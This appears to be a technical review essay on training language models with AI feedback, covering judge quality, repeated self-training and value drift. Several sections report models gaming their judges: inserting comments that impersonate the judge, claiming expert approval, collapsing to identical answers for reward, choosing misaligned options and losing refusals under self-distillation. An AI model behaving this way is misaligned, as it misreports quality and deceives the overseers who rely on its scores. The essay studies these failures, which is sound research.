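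In this example, aiming at both values gives up little of the possible improvement in either. A constitution aimed halfway between them improves each value by 87% as much as one aimed exactly at that value would. A constitution aimed only at helpfulness achieves all of the possible gain in helpfulness and half of the possible gain in harmlessness. Where to aim depends on how much each value matters, which Young rightly calls a normative choice.

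Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, made that choice explicit by using GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts to train a separate preference model for each of about a dozen principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and combining their scores. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting Llama 2 7B to a version trained with a single preference model and principles from Bai and colleagues. In the linear model, a weighted sum of directions is another direction, so separate models should bring no advantage. The benefit may instead come from asking simpler questions, because the preference models predicted verdicts on single principles much more accurately than overall human preferences.

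Williams first fitted the weights to human preference data. Only the sycophancy principle received a negative weight, because the responses people preferred were more flattering than the ones they rejected. With separate models, a developer can set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new verdicts. Doing so slightly lowered agreement with the human data, as one would expect if people tended to prefer flattering responses.

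## What limits how good the model can get, and does the limit rise with scale?

A constitution can only help a judge model use information that its activations already contain. If a harmful answer and a harmless one had the same representation, no principle would let the judge tell them apart. Young therefore argues that the quality of a model's representations limits how good RLAIF can make it, and that this limit rises as models grow.

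### The ceiling for a choice between two responses

In the linear model, the true value of a response is S = ⟨h, v*⟩ + ε, where ε is the part that the representation misses. Encoding quality, ρ, is the correlation between true value and the part that the representation captures:

$$\rho^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\langle h,v^*\rangle)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

If the representation captures 64% of the variance in true value, ρ is 0.8.

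Suppose a judge has to choose between two responses whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A random choice has an average value of zero. A perfect judge always takes the better response, and the larger of two such draws averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. The best judge that has only the representation takes the response with the higher ⟨h, v*⟩. These scores have a standard deviation of ρσ, so the higher of the two averages ρσ/√π. Since ε is unrelated to the scores and averages zero, the chosen response's true value also averages ρσ/√π. Compared with the perfect judge, the loss is

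$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}-\frac{\rho\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

With ρ = 0.8 and σ = 1, choosing the better of two responses gains 0.56 with a perfect judge and 0.45 with the model's judge, a loss of 0.11. With 16 responses to choose from, the gains are 1.77 and 1.41, and the loss grows to about 0.35. The model's judge gets 80% of the possible gain in both cases.

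All this assumes the constitution makes the judge score responses exactly along v*. Otherwise the judge's correlation with true value is ρ times the cosine between v_c and v*, so an imperfect prompt lowers the correlation below the limit set by the representation.

### From a pair to a trained policy

Young states the theorem for trained policies, but the proof covers only a choice between two responses. Young appeals to "standard arguments" for the rest without giving them.

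The normal case is simple enough to work out. If training moves the policy a KL divergence of D from its starting point, and the judge's scores have a correlation of r with true value, average value rises by

$$r\,\sigma\sqrt{2D}$$

A perfect judge has r = 1, and the best judge that has only the representation has r = ρ. When both policies have moved equally far, the loss is (1 − ρ)σ√(2D). With ρ = 0.8 and σ = 1, that is 0.04 at D = 0.02 and 0.8 at D = 8. The theorem gives a minimum loss of 0.11. As a bound on equally trained policies, this fails for light training, where the loss is smaller, and is far too weak for heavy training.

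In this model, ρ measures efficiency. A judge with ρ = 0.4 can produce the same improvement as one with ρ = 0.8 if training moves the policy four times as far in KL divergence. Improvement has a ceiling only if something else limits that distance, such as the KL penalty or the range of responses the starting model can produce.

### Do larger judges encode values better?

The scaling claim is that the ceiling rises with a model's size and training data if encoding quality does. As evidence, Young cites Lee and colleagues' comparison of three PaLM 2 judges of different sizes, and says that "alignment quality" falls consistently across tasks as the judge gets smaller. But the figures measure how often the judges agreed with human preferences, and Lee and colleagues varied the judge's size only for summaries.

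Agreement can still give a rough estimate of ρ. If human labels are always right and the prompt brings out everything the representation contains, the normal model that earlier gave 0.39 for the extra-small judge implies that a judge agreeing with people on a share a of pairs has

$$\rho=\sin\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

| Judge | Agreement with raters | Implied ρ | Implied ρ, allowing for raters' errors | Choice depends on order |
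|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 78.0% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 18% |
| Small | 73.8% | 0.68 | 0.81 | 21% |
| Extra-small | 62.7% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 56% |

The fourth column does not assume that human labels are always right. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that this dataset's raters agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time. If two raters agree on 75% of pairs and their errors are independent, each has a correlation of about 0.84 with the standard they share, and even a perfect judge would match a single rater only 82% of the time. The large judge's 78% is then close to the maximum. But the figures in this column are probably too high, because the researchers kept only pairs on which the rater was highly confident. Raters presumably agree more often on those pairs, which are also easier for a judge.

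Agreement therefore rises with size. It is less clear whether larger models also represent quality better, because the extra-small judge has a position bias. The order of the summaries decided its choice in 56% of pairs, and in nearly all of those it picked the second summary. If its averaged verdicts on those pairs were no better than chance, it must have been right on about 79% of the remaining pairs, compared with 80% for the small judge and 84% for the large one. This calculation is crude, and the pairs where order doesn't change a weak judge's choice are probably the easy ones. Still, it suggests that much of the extra-small judge's low score could come from position bias rather than a poor representation of quality.

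*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a newer test that covers more models, compared 12 judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. It scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights the three possible verdicts (first response, second response or tie) equally. Llama 3.1 scored 40.7 with 70 billion parameters and 24.2 with 8 billion, and Qwen 2.5 scored 38.6 with 72 billion and 25.8 with 7 billion. Part of the difference is again unrelated to values, since the two small models failed to give a readable verdict about a quarter of the time and these failures counted as errors. Newer models also need fewer parameters to judge well. Qwen3, with 32 billion, scored 46.5, almost level with GPT-5 at 46.8.

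### Why a poor judge can train a good policy

If the implied correlations of 0.77 and 0.39 were right, the large judge should have produced about twice as much improvement as the extra-small one for the same amount of training. But raters preferred the large judge's policy to the baseline 71% of the time and the extra-small judge's policy 68% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Assuming normal distributions as before, these win rates imply that the extra-small judge produced about 85% of the large judge's improvement.

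The explanation may lie in the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose a judge is right 62.7% of the time and its errors are independent of the content. Its majority verdict over 101 pairs that all test the same distinction, such as whether a summary leaves out the main point, would be right 99.6% of the time. Fitting a reward model to many pairs has a similar effect. Random errors make the fitted reward smaller without changing which answers it favours, and a weaker KL penalty can compensate for that.

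A judge that is always right about 62.7% of distinctions and always wrong about the rest would agree with people just as often, but more pairs would only teach the reward model the judge's mistakes more precisely. In the linear model, these errors turn v_c away from v*.

The extra-small judge's most conspicuous fault was a bias towards the second position. Lee and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this bias acted like random error, which training could largely remove. Some of the judge's errors did not cancel, however. The reward model fitted to its verdicts matched human preferences on 66.4% of pairs, compared with 74.2% for the one fitted to the large judge's verdicts. This difference hardly showed in the final summaries, perhaps because accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how useful a reward model is, as Lee and colleagues suspect.

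Young advises developers to spend more on a larger judge than on more preference pairs. This is good advice when a judge's errors are systematic. When the errors are random, using more pairs from a small judge can work as well as using a larger one, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment the small judge worked nearly as well.

### Coherent values are not necessarily good ones

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have consistent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then checked sets of three outcomes for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models generally had fewer cycles and firmer preferences. In the largest models, less than 1% of these sets formed cycles, compared with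 the 25% expected from random choices.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that this shows coherent values and devised a harder test. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. The model then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes. A model with coherent values should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one, so they counted how often this held across all seven versions.

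| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best both times, and reasoning helped the smallest model more than extra size did. The test is strict, since a drop from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time still passes, because its win rate never falls, so the measure partly rewards extreme preferences.

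Neither study measures encoding quality. A model can rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still rank them badly. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, report models that valued AIs above people. Coherence matters for RLAIF because a judge with unstable preferences gives noisy labels, but noise harms training less than other faults in the labels do.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on the representations themselves by comparing how models arrange 66 values. They compared a small model (7 to 8 billion parameters) with a large one (30 to 32 billion) in each of two families. The rank correlations between small and large were 0.92 and 0.93 for DPO, and 0.87 in both families for training on demonstrations. The roughly fourfold increase in size evidently did little to rearrange the values. It may still have made the representation more precise, which this comparison would not detect.

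### Can pretraining text raise the ceiling?

If a model learns about values in pretraining, developers could try to raise the limit by changing the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments), varying only the text about AI. In one version of the training text, about 1% consisted of synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well. A second version included similar documents in which the AI acts badly, and a third left out most discussion of AI.

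The researchers tested the models on scenarios with two options, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. The rate was 51% after training on the documents about bad conduct, 31% after filtering and 9% after training on the documents about good conduct. On scenarios not covered by the researchers' documents, training on good conduct still cut the rate from 40% to 6%. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained on good conduct.

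These effects are large, but they concern which option a model picks. In the latent-value account, the documents may have turned the generation direction w towards v* without improving the representation. A model that picks the misaligned option half the time might still represent the difference between the options perfectly. Tice and colleagues did not test Constitutional AI, but they released their models, so other researchers could have each model judge the same pairs of answers under the same constitution.

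One surprising result suggests that the text may also have affected the representation. After further training, the model trained on text about bad conduct chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model did. We would expect this if the bad examples had pushed w the wrong way but taught the model to recognise bad conduct, so that later training could correct w. But when the researchers added the documents only late in training, some of the models stayed worse.

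OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similarly odd result in March 2026. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model reads a smaller set of selected documents. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good conduct and another on 230,000 about bad conduct. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

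On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, though closer together. On a range of conversational tests, the model trained on documents about good conduct and the one trained on documents about bad conduct performed about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The three models showed no clear difference on tests where models act as agents. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document may make alignment more salient to the model. If so, documents about bad conduct could help a model used as a judge as much as documents about good conduct. This is a guess, because the researchers did not use any of the models as a judge.

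Other experiments show how easily the effect on behaviour can disappear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same answer. When the two later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time. With 164 of the 8,192 examples changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate was 13%.

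The model with the changed examples could still explain the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. In a related experiment that used reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but then picked the cheapest crew. Knowledge of the charter can therefore survive without governing behaviour. The latent-value account predicts that such a model could return to following the charter by judging its own decisions under it, but Baines and colleagues did not try this.

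They did test whether reading about a rule is enough to make a model follow it. Fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read the charter and 19% if it had not. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced demonstrations of those two clauses in the reading material with descriptions. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on which specification they read about beforehand.

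### Values that are rare in pretraining

Young predicts that RLAIF will fail for values that pretraining text rarely covers, such as culture-specific norms and norms that changed after the model's training. Igbo culture is a reasonable test because models learn mostly from English and a few other widely written languages, though about 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 296 multiple-choice questions written with native speakers.

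For 59 of the questions, the models also had to explain the answer in a few sentences without seeing the options, and a linguist who is a native speaker graded the explanations. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0% of the time. GPT-4o mini scored 87.0% and 2.3%. Model size made little difference to the explanations. The largest open model, with 120 billion parameters, got 3.4% fully correct.

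The multiple-choice options make the right answers easier to guess, so this apparently enormous generation-judgment gap may overstate how promising Igbo culture is as a subject for self-judging. For example, one question is about a proverb on sharing with the extended family before the nuclear family, and one wrong option recommends strictly equal individual portions for the sake of absolute egalitarianism. A model could rule that option out without knowing the proverb.

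Grading explanations is closer to what a judge does in RLAIF. When Gemini graded the other seven models' explanations, its grades for language quality closely matched the linguist's, with a weighted kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On whether the explanations were true to Igbo culture, kappa was below 0.12 because Gemini's grades were far too high.

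That supports Young's prediction, although less strongly than it appears from the numbers. The linguist gave nearly all of these explanations zero for cultural truth, and kappa tends to be low when almost every answer gets the same grade. If Gemini overrated both answers in a pair by the same amount, the errors would cancel out in RLAIF. Uzor and colleagues also used only one linguist, so they could not measure how often two experts would agree.

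The results in *PRIMEAPE* match the prediction less closely. Judges agreed with people most in Hindi, where the median macro-F1 was 56.2, compared with 35.4 to 44.5 in the other six languages, including English. Ties probably explain this more than values do, because judges called far fewer ties than people did, and the Hindi annotators rarely called one on naturalness or overall quality. On safety in Yoruba, only two of the 12 judges did better than a rule that always gives the most common verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues translated the non-English requests from English, so their benchmark mainly tests judgment in other languages, not knowledge of local norms.

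The judges' shared errors are more worrying for RLAIF. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (kappa of 0.46 against 0.28), and on 8.9% of comparisons all five gave the same verdict and the annotators disagreed with it. In more than half of these cases, the annotators saw a tie. These are systematic errors, which more labels cannot remove. Adding judges does not remove them either, since a majority vote of the five did no better than the best single judge.

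### Does human feedback fill the gap?

Young proposes a division of labour in which AI feedback handles the 95% of cases that pretraining covers and human feedback handles the rest. The 95% has no source. Young also conjectures that the information from the two is roughly additive. If AI verdicts A and human verdicts B make independent errors about true value X, then together they provide

$$I(X;A,B)=I(X;A)+I(X;B)-I(A;B)$$

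bits. The last term is the overlap between them, so the information is additive only when the two kinds of verdict have nothing in common. On ordinary questions, where a good judge agrees with people most of the time, the overlap is large.

Lee and colleagues tried combining human and AI labels to train a policy that summarizes Reddit posts. Raters preferred its summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, and they preferred those of a policy trained on human labels alone to the baseline's 74% of the time. The difference was not significant. This doesn't refute the proposal, because summaries of Reddit posts hardly involve rare values. A fair test would use subjects on which the AI judge is known to be weak.

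In the linear model, human feedback has the same limit as the best constitution if representations stay fixed during training. A reward model fitted to human labels also scores answers by a weighted sum of the entries of h, and no such sum can have a correlation with true value above ρ. Human labels can correct a judge that uses the wrong direction, but they can't make up for information about value that the representation lacks unless training changes the representation. Pan and colleagues' measurements showed that real fine-tuning does change representations, so Young's practical advice may well be right even though the mathematics in the paper doesn't support it.

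People can also add a rare value by writing it into the constitution. They could have done this with the preference for poems about the sun that Wen and colleagues invented. RLAIF can therefore teach a value that pretraining never covered, as long as the judge has learned what the words in the principle mean. This is harder for much of culture. For example, a principle about respecting Igbo funeral customs is of little use if the judge hasn't learned what those customs are.

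In those cases somebody who knows the customs has to label the answers, and ordinary crowdworkers would not be suitable. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training on AI feedback first and then collecting human labels on the resulting policy's answers. The scarce experts could then spend their time on the mistakes that AI feedback had left behind.

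## What happens when the model keeps training on its own judgments?

After a round of RLAIF, developers can use the new policy as the judge for the next round. Young considers two possible outcomes. If the constitution brings out the same direction v_c in each new model, the generation direction turns further towards v_c every round, and alignment improves until it reaches the limit set by encoding quality. If training changes the representations, the same constitution may bring out a different direction each time, and that direction could drift towards harm. Young leaves analyzing both cases to future work.

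In the first case, each round adds λv_c in the linear model, so after t rounds the policy follows w + tλv_c. In Young's worked example, the cosine with true value rises from 0.10 to 0.63 after one round, 0.78 after two and 0.92 after ten. It approaches 0.95, the constitution direction's correlation with true value, so repetition cannot correct a badly aimed constitution. Ten rounds have the same effect as one round with a KL penalty one tenth as strong, if each round penalises drift from the previous model. If every round instead penalises drift from the original model, rounds after the first change nothing.

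The gains level off in this model because the policy's replies lose their variety. With the two answers from the worked example, the share of harmless replies rises from 60% to 98.5% in the first round and to 99.97% in the second. If the policy's representations instead followed a normal distribution, every round would bring the same gain, however low the encoding quality.

### How quickly the gains level off

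Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of judging, filtering and retraining on four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. When the 7B model judged answers by the probability it assigned to "Correct" instead of writing a verdict, the gap closed after one round. Part of the first round's improvement came from the 7B and 14B models learning the answer format that the test required, rather than from their judgments.

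The models also lost variety. Song and colleagues measured the share of problems that the 7B model solved at least once in k attempts. Over the rounds, this share rose for small k but fell for large k, so the model became more reliable on problems it could usually solve but stopped finding some correct answers it had found only occasionally.

When the researchers replaced the judge with the true answers, the share for large k did not fall, so retraining on the model's own text was not enough to cause this loss. The share still fell when they used the 72B model as the judge. The likely cause is that an imperfect judge accepts some wrong answers and the model learns to repeat them, a problem that a stronger judge reduces but does not prevent.

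Open-ended requests may leave more room for repeated gains. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment, the newer model led its predecessor by 44 percentage points after the first round of self-judging and still led by 35 after the second. But two rounds are too few to show where the gains would stop.

### The solver-verifier equations

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole course of such training with two equations. The "solver" is the model answering once. The "verifier" is the same model choosing among 16 of its answers. It discards those it scores below a threshold and, from the rest, keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The model then trains on the chosen answers.

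Let U_s be the solver's average uncertainty, meaning minus the log-probability that the model gives to its answer, and let U_v be the same quantity for the chosen answers. Lower is better for both. The gap is G = U_s − U_v, and the equations say that it drives all the improvement:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha k\,(G-G_\infty),\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta k\,(G-G_\infty)$$

Here t is the number of passes through the training data, G_∞ is the gap at which progress stops, and k sets the overall speed. The constants α and β set how strongly the gap improves the solver and the verifier, respectively, with α larger than β. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Sun and colleagues borrowed the form of the equations from potential energy in physics and did not derive it from how neural networks learn.

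Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\frac{dG}{dt}=-k(\alpha-\beta)(G-G_\infty)$$

The gap therefore closes at a rate proportional to its distance from G_∞, which means exponential decay:

$$G(t)=G_\infty+(G_0-G_\infty)\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

where G_0 is the starting gap. Putting this back into the first equation and integrating gives the solver's path:

$$U_s(t)=U_s(0)-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\,(G_0-G_\infty)\left(1-e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}\right)$$

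The verifier's path is the same with β in place of α in the numerator.

Suppose the solver starts at 100 and the verifier at 70, with α = 0.3, β = 0.1, k = 1 and G_∞ = 6. The gap starts at 30, which is 24 points above its final value, and each pass removes about 18% of the remaining distance.

| Passes | Solver's uncertainty | Verifier's uncertainty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
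| 5 | 77.2 | 62.4 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 68.9 | 59.6 | 9.2 |
| Limit | 64 | 58 | 6 |

The solver ends up better than the verifier was at the start, because the verifier improves as well. A better verifier also raises the limit. If it had started at 60 instead of 70, the solver would have ended at 49. But the equations also imply that a solver that starts out worse can end up better. With the verifier starting at 70, a solver that starts at 110 ends at 59, ahead of the one that started at 100. A worse start should not produce a better model, so the formula is safer for describing one training run than for comparing models.

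Sun and colleagues trained four small models for ten passes, mainly on mathematics. Exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in the measured uncertainties. This is weaker support than it sounds, because each curve has three adjustable numbers and many other curves that flatten out would fit about as well.

A bigger problem with measuring capability by the model's own uncertainty is that training on the chosen answers makes them more probable whether or not they are right. In most cases accuracy rose as uncertainty fell. Phi-4-mini's accuracy, for example, rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on the harder of two mathematics datasets, measured on its training problems. But when Phi-3.5-mini trained on the same dataset, its accuracy started to fall after several passes while its uncertainty kept falling, so by Sun and colleagues' measure it would still count as improving. They suspect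 that it was choosing wrong answers that it found very probable.

### When the judge's errors depend on the response

Young assumes that ε, the part of true value that the representation h misses, is independent of h. Training changes only how often the policy produces each h, so ε still averages zero among the new policy's responses, and responses that the judge overrates because of ε don't become more common. If the constitution direction also matches the value direction exactly, the covariance between score and value equals the variance of the score. Variance is never negative, so training can't lower average value, however long it continues.

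Real judges make mistakes that depend on what they read. Write r for the judge's score, S for true value and e = r − S for the amount by which the judge overrates a response. The rate at which further training improves average value is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,r)=\mathrm{Var}(r)-\mathrm{Cov}(e,r)$$

Training starts to do harm when each extra point of score brings, on average, more than one extra point of overrating. This can happen late in training even if the judge ranked the starting policy's answers well.

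For example, suppose that 60% of a model's answers are mediocre, with a value of 0, and 39% are good, with a value of 2. The judge scores both kinds correctly. The last 1% use a trick, such as claiming that an expert has approved the answer. Their value is −1, but the judge gives them a score of 3.

| Training strength λ | Share of trick answers | Judge's average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
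| 0 | 1% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.73 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 16% | 2.11 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 58% | 2.58 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 91% | 2.91 | −0.74 |

The judge's score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the model was steadily improving. True value doubles and then falls below where it started.

This example fits Young's linear formulas if the representation has a coordinate for the trick and v_c points partly along it. The linear model can therefore show a decline, as long as v_c differs from v* and the representations aren't normally distributed. With a normal distribution, the covariance stays the same throughout training, so a constitution that helps at first keeps helping. Young mentions reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit flaws in its reward, but treats it separately from the analysis of representations.

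### Judges that favour their own writing

One possible source of such errors is a judge's preference for its own output. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own mathematics answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10, though the smallest model got only about one problem in nine right. They call this self-bias and note that Xu and colleagues also reported it in 2024. But they did not compare these scores with the scores the models gave other models' answers, so the models may have scored all answers generously.

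When the model is equally lenient towards both answers in a pair, the leniency mostly cancels out. It still causes some errors when scores are capped at 10, because a good answer cannot score higher than a bad one that already has a 10.

A preference for text that the model itself finds likely would do more harm. In the linear model, such a judge scores along v_c + κw, where κ measures the strength of the preference. If each round's policy becomes the next judge, the generation direction changes by

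$$w_{t+1}=(1+\lambda\kappa)\,w_t+\lambda v_c$$

so the existing preferences grow by a constant factor each time. With κ = 0.5, λ = 1 and the numbers from Young's example, the cosine with true value approaches 0.78 instead of 0.95. It approaches the same figure if the judge stays frozen, but the length of the policy's vector, which determines how strongly it concentrates on its favourite answers, is then about 14 after ten rounds. When the judge changes with the policy, the length is about 146. Updating the judge would make the policy lose variety much faster without aiming it any better.

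### Collapse when the reward is agreement with oneself

Shafayat and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the model was rewarded only for agreeing with its own most common answer. Their experiments concern mathematical correctness, not values. On two of the three training sets, the 7B model did about as well on new problems as a copy trained with the true answers. On the hardest set, it kept pace with the copy for the first 400 to 600 steps and reached about three quarters of the copy's eventual performance, but then its performance collapsed.

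At the moment of collapse, the reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from its starting point. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This maximizes the reward because all 32 attempts at each question agree. Training on an easier set instead of the hard problems also led to collapse after more than two passes.

Shafayat and colleagues found three remedies:

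- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, and 1% of the training data was enough for this.
- They took the majority answers from the starting model once and kept them fixed, which made training stable and gave similar accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented the collapse even over three passes. The model could pick these out without knowing the answers, by how often its own attempts agreed.

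The success of fixed labels suggests that updating the judge gained little here and made training less stable. With fixed labels, giving the same answer to every question no longer earns much reward. Harmlessness has no final answers to store, but developers can do something similar by having the starting model judge a fixed set of its own answer pairs and then running DPO on the verdicts. The policy then can't search for new ways to fool the judge, though it can still learn the mistakes in its verdicts. Stopping at the right moment is harder to do for harmlessness, because someone has to supply trustworthy value judgments to show when training has passed its peak.

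### Debate as a remedy

A frozen judge can still be exploited if it keeps scoring new answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind showed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the frozen judge. The trained model was not judging itself, and the task again had correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

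With ordinary AI feedback, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, the same pattern as in the table of trick answers. The policy learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments that impersonated the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The exploitation started sooner when the judge compared two solutions, as in most RLAIF, than when it scored them one at a time.

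To address this, the researchers also trained the same policy as a critic that argues against each solution. The judge reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times. If a share r of the votes accept the solution, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. This encourages the critic to point out the mistake when the judge would otherwise overrate a wrong answer.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% for ordinary AI feedback and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary feedback and true answers. Accuracy with debate then stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because developers often have no true answers for deciding when to stop training. Some of this stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning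 rate and spent only half of each batch on writing solutions, but slower training would not so easily explain the higher peak.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew long and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit them to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic bluffed and invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. The critic also had to learn alongside the solver, because a frozen critic did no better than ordinary AI feedback.

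Debate may work less well for questions of values. A critic can point to a faulty step in a calculation, but Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones when no objective answer exists. Debate could also make the policy overly cautious and evasive, because a critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer has an incentive to find something harmful in every useful reply. No experiment covered here tested debate on harmlessness.

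### Drift in values

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) ran experiments that do concern values. They gave two 14-billion-parameter models 20 harmful requests, which both models at first refused or answered safely. They then added an innocuous cue to each request, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and trained each model to make the same predictions without the cue as it had made with it. The updated model supplied the predictions for the next step. Cursor used hints in a similar way to train Composer 2.5.

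After training with "Excellent" on answers the models had written with that cue in view, compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. When the models wrote their training answers without the cue, compliance rose to between 47% and 57%. Feedback from a simulated user who praised the model's refusals also raised Qwen3's compliance, to as much as 64%. The researchers picked the stage of training at which the models scored worst on two safety tests, so these figures are worst cases rather than typical results. The effect was more severe in larger models.

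This is the closest evidence for Young's second possibility, in which a fixed text's effect changes as the model changes. It is not RLAIF, though, because no judge scores or compares the answers. Before training, adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to a request lowered compliance or left it about the same. A developer who tested the cues only on the starting model would have had no reason to expect harm.

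A constitution is less likely to have such an effect than a remark about owls, because it specifies what the judge should look for. When the cue was "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same. Randomly generated harmless requests did not cause the problem, but mixing them with the harmful ones gave no protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did find harmless requests that caused it, by calculating which training steps would make unsafe answers more likely. They suggest using the same calculation to filter training data, as a rough first safeguard.

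Young recommends monitoring repeated RLAIF for such shifts and testing the constitution on models from several stages of training. One simple way would be to have each new judge apply the constitution to the same human-labelled answer pairs before its judgments are used in training. A drop in agreement with the human labels would reveal drift in the judge. People would also need to label some of the latest policy's answers, because the old pairs would not include any new ways the policy had learned to fool the judge.
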